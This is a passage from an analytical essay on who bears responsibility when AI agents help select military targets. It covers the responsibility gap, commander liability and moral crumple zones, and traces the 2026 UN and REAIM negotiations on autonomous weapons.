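The proposed controls also weaken Davidovic's claim that the problem probably cannot be mitigated. If a fixed program lets the agent mark a vehicle as hostile only when two independent sensors agree, whoever wrote that rule has decided how much evidence is enough, and an investigator can ask them why. Davidovic points out that a language model may still have to interpret such rules. It might well have to judge whether both sensors saw the same vehicle. Her case is still stronger against an agent with wide freedom than against one with narrow limits.

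### Human staffs also interpret

Commanders rarely see raw evidence, because analysts decide which reports matter and staff officers summarise them. At Kunduz the ground commander requested fire on a compound he could not see, relying on what Afghan partners had told him. By Davidovic's test, the partners' description probably explains the strike better than the commander's request does. But if commanders exercised no judgement whenever other people selected their evidence, few commanders of large forces would ever have exercised any.

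This reply refutes the idea that a commander must personally weigh the evidence. But a human staff still differs from an agent, because a person on the staff made the judgement that explains the strike. Hickman's team could ask the air controller where his description came from. An analyst who discarded a report can explain why, and can lose their job if the explanation is bad.

An agent's choice may be as easy to explain as a person's, or easier, because investigators can rerun the step if someone has kept the records. But nobody can hold the agent accountable for that choice.

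The police analogy also suggests a remedy short of a ban. Police officers still select evidence, but many legal systems require them to pass on material that helps the defence. A similar rule could require an agent to store the best evidence against striking each target and show it to the commander. This would help an investigator considerably, but it would help the commander only if there were time to read the evidence. The agent would also still choose what to include.

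### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody will be responsible for a machine's actions is older than language models. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. But a machine that keeps learning in use may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of what they did.

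Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if a weapon that chose its own targets committed a war crime, no one could fairly be held responsible. Its designers might have warned that it was unpredictable, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Davidovic extends a related worry even to software that only advises.

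Nguyen and colleagues ask which gaps in accountability can be closed. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they list 20 conditions that undermine accountability and sort them by how hard they are to fix. Some need only ordinary management, such as naming the person in charge. Most need new laws or incentives, which people who benefit from the current arrangements may resist. No reform can change the hardest ones, because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. In those cases, institutions can only make people liable regardless of fault or restrict where the system may be used.

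They found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, the only system they examined. An army would probably do better on several of them because it has a chain of command, but it faces the same choice between making people liable and restricting use.

### Faulting the commander's choice

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler opposes prohibiting military AI and argues for making people liable. He thinks any accountability gap results from what institutions choose or neglect to do. His chapter appears in a book from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US defence institute.

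He begins by separating traceability, a technical property of a system, from accountability, a moral and legal relation between people. Better logs cannot create accountability, but they can supply the evidence for holding a commander to account. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when a negligent collision occurs. The navy relieves her of command anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her.

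Filler accepts that some systems are unpredictable, but he holds commanders responsible for dealing with that. The law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of the weapons they use. A commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it". On this view, the officer in Sparrow's example is responsible for choosing the weapon, even without having chosen the target.

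This closes much of the gap. A commander who let a poorly tested agent select targets in a crowded city would be at fault for that choice, even if nobody could have predicted which building it would pick. A commander who fired inaccurate rockets into a town would be at fault in the same way.

The reply works less well for an agent that has passed good tests. Suppose it misidentifies one target in 1,000, while human analysts misidentify five. A commander who knows this acts reasonably in choosing the agent, but some family will eventually lose people to an error that was nobody's fault. Human analysts make blameless mistakes too, though an inquiry can find out whether an analyst was careless. The commander could still lose the command, but a criminal court would generally need to find personal fault to convict.

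Filler's standard could also exclude many of the agents that Davidovic objects to. Given the limits that Richard and colleagues found in current testing methods, a commander who followed Filler strictly would have to refuse such an agent until someone could say when it was reliable. Unlike a ban, this refusal would end once the tests improved. But commanders would decide for themselves when the tests had improved enough, and the Pentagon tells them in its 2026 strategy that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

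### Blame for the nearest operator

In practice, the blame may not reach the commander. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that the human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

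An officer who approves targets is an obvious person to hold responsible. But if a campaign leaves one minute for each target, the officer is signing approvals at a pace someone else set. Filler expects senior leaders to benefit by claiming that they lacked the knowledge or control to be responsible. He compares AI to a "moral car wash", because layers of software and confidence scores let leaders treat a killing as technically authorised without feeling that they chose it.

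Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for someone who is formally in charge but has no real authority to intervene. They found only three relevant passages in the papers and three in the interviews, so it may be uncommon or understudied. The Kabul strike does not clearly fit Elish's warning either, since the US military disciplined nobody for it. An organisation may also protect itself by spreading responsibility until no individual seems to deserve punishment.

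The rule that a commander answers for everything the command does is a good reply to Elish if a forum applies it. To do so, the forum needs evidence about the people above the operator, so the record should show who set the number of targets, how many reviewers there were and whether anyone had complained about the workload. Signed approvals without this information could make Elish's problem worse, because the operator's decision would be the easiest to prove.

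### When the state answers

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whether they use a rifle, a missile or an agent, so there is no responsibility gap at the level of the state. A government cannot avoid its obligations by showing that no individual was at fault, and it can compensate a victim's family without finding out which component failed. Filler also holds states accountable for the laws and institutions that govern their military systems.

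This answers part of the question about remedies, but it depends on the state admitting what happened or a court having jurisdiction over the state. The United States made payments after Kabul, where it had admitted its mistake, but the families in Minab have no obvious court that could compel it to pay. Compensation also comes from taxpayers, so the people who chose the system or set the pace may lose nothing, and a state could compensate the victims of every mistaken strike without explaining how any of the mistakes happened.

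### What a ban might give up

A ban could also lead to more deaths. Filler argues that a commander who chooses a less discriminating human process over a more precise AI system is not innocent, because the commander has accepted avoidable deaths. If an agent really would have noticed the playground at Minab, a rule that kept agents out of the headquarters would be hard to defend.

However, greater accuracy does not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose analysts prepare 1,000 targets and get 2 per cent of them wrong, which makes 20 mistaken strikes. An agent halves the error rate, but its speed lets the force attack 3,000 targets:

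3,000 × 0.01 = 30

The force now makes 30 mistaken strikes. Comparing error rates alone would miss this increase, though the increase does not settle the matter, because the force might also end the war sooner. The comparison also requires reliable figures from combat, which armed forces seldom publish. The US Air Force's encouraging results come from planning trials and do not measure harm to civilians.

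Some opponents would reject even a demonstrably more accurate system, so evidence about accuracy cannot resolve their disagreement with people who judge by outcomes. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, called leaving the decision to kill to an algorithm "a moral red line", according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). She was speaking of weapons that make that decision by themselves, and in her view better technology could not fix the problem. Filler also takes the dignity of the person killed seriously, but notes that people who judge by outcomes may care more about saving lives.

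A ban on agents in data fusion would be particularly hard to enforce. Outsiders can sometimes examine the remains of a weapon, as they did at Minab, but they cannot tell whether a language model or a team of analysts compiled the target list. The same agent might also summarise fuel reports and target intelligence on the same day.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments largely agree that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about whether to write new law. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The negotiators' December 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Davidovic reports growing agreement that people can exercise this judgment before they deploy a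 weapon.

Filler describes a similar view among the United States and several allies. They increasingly define control by whether a system follows human intent rather than whether someone can interrupt it. China has also told the convention's members that humans must remain responsible for military AI.

The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was meant to decide the next step. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, with a 2028 deadline. As the meeting opened, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia seemed likely to resist. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed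 five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the proposal shrank.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Agree an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
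| Saturday, about 02:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 03:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates said about closed meetings. But news agencies confirm the outcome. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. Any party can still block the final text.

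States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as other states did for landmines and cluster munitions. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined those two earlier treaties.

The talks concern weapons, so even if they succeed, the resulting rules might not cover the agents Davidovic has in mind. An agent that merges intelligence for a commander does not fire a weapon and could fall outside the rules. The existing law of war would still apply to an attack the commander orders, and Hinds told NPR that the commander would remain accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

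### The summit on responsible military AI

A separate series of international meetings, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), covers military AI more broadly. A REAIM commission's 2025 report covers the whole life of an AI system, so its advice extends to planning and intelligence software. Davidovic, who presented her argument at the 2026 summit, says the erosion of human judgement about the use of force is a central concern of the report.

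Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at that summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. The principles are not binding, and the United States and China did not endorse them. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published before the summit, describes REAIM as valuable for bringing policymakers and technical experts together, but less representative than the UN talks and less likely to produce an official agreement.
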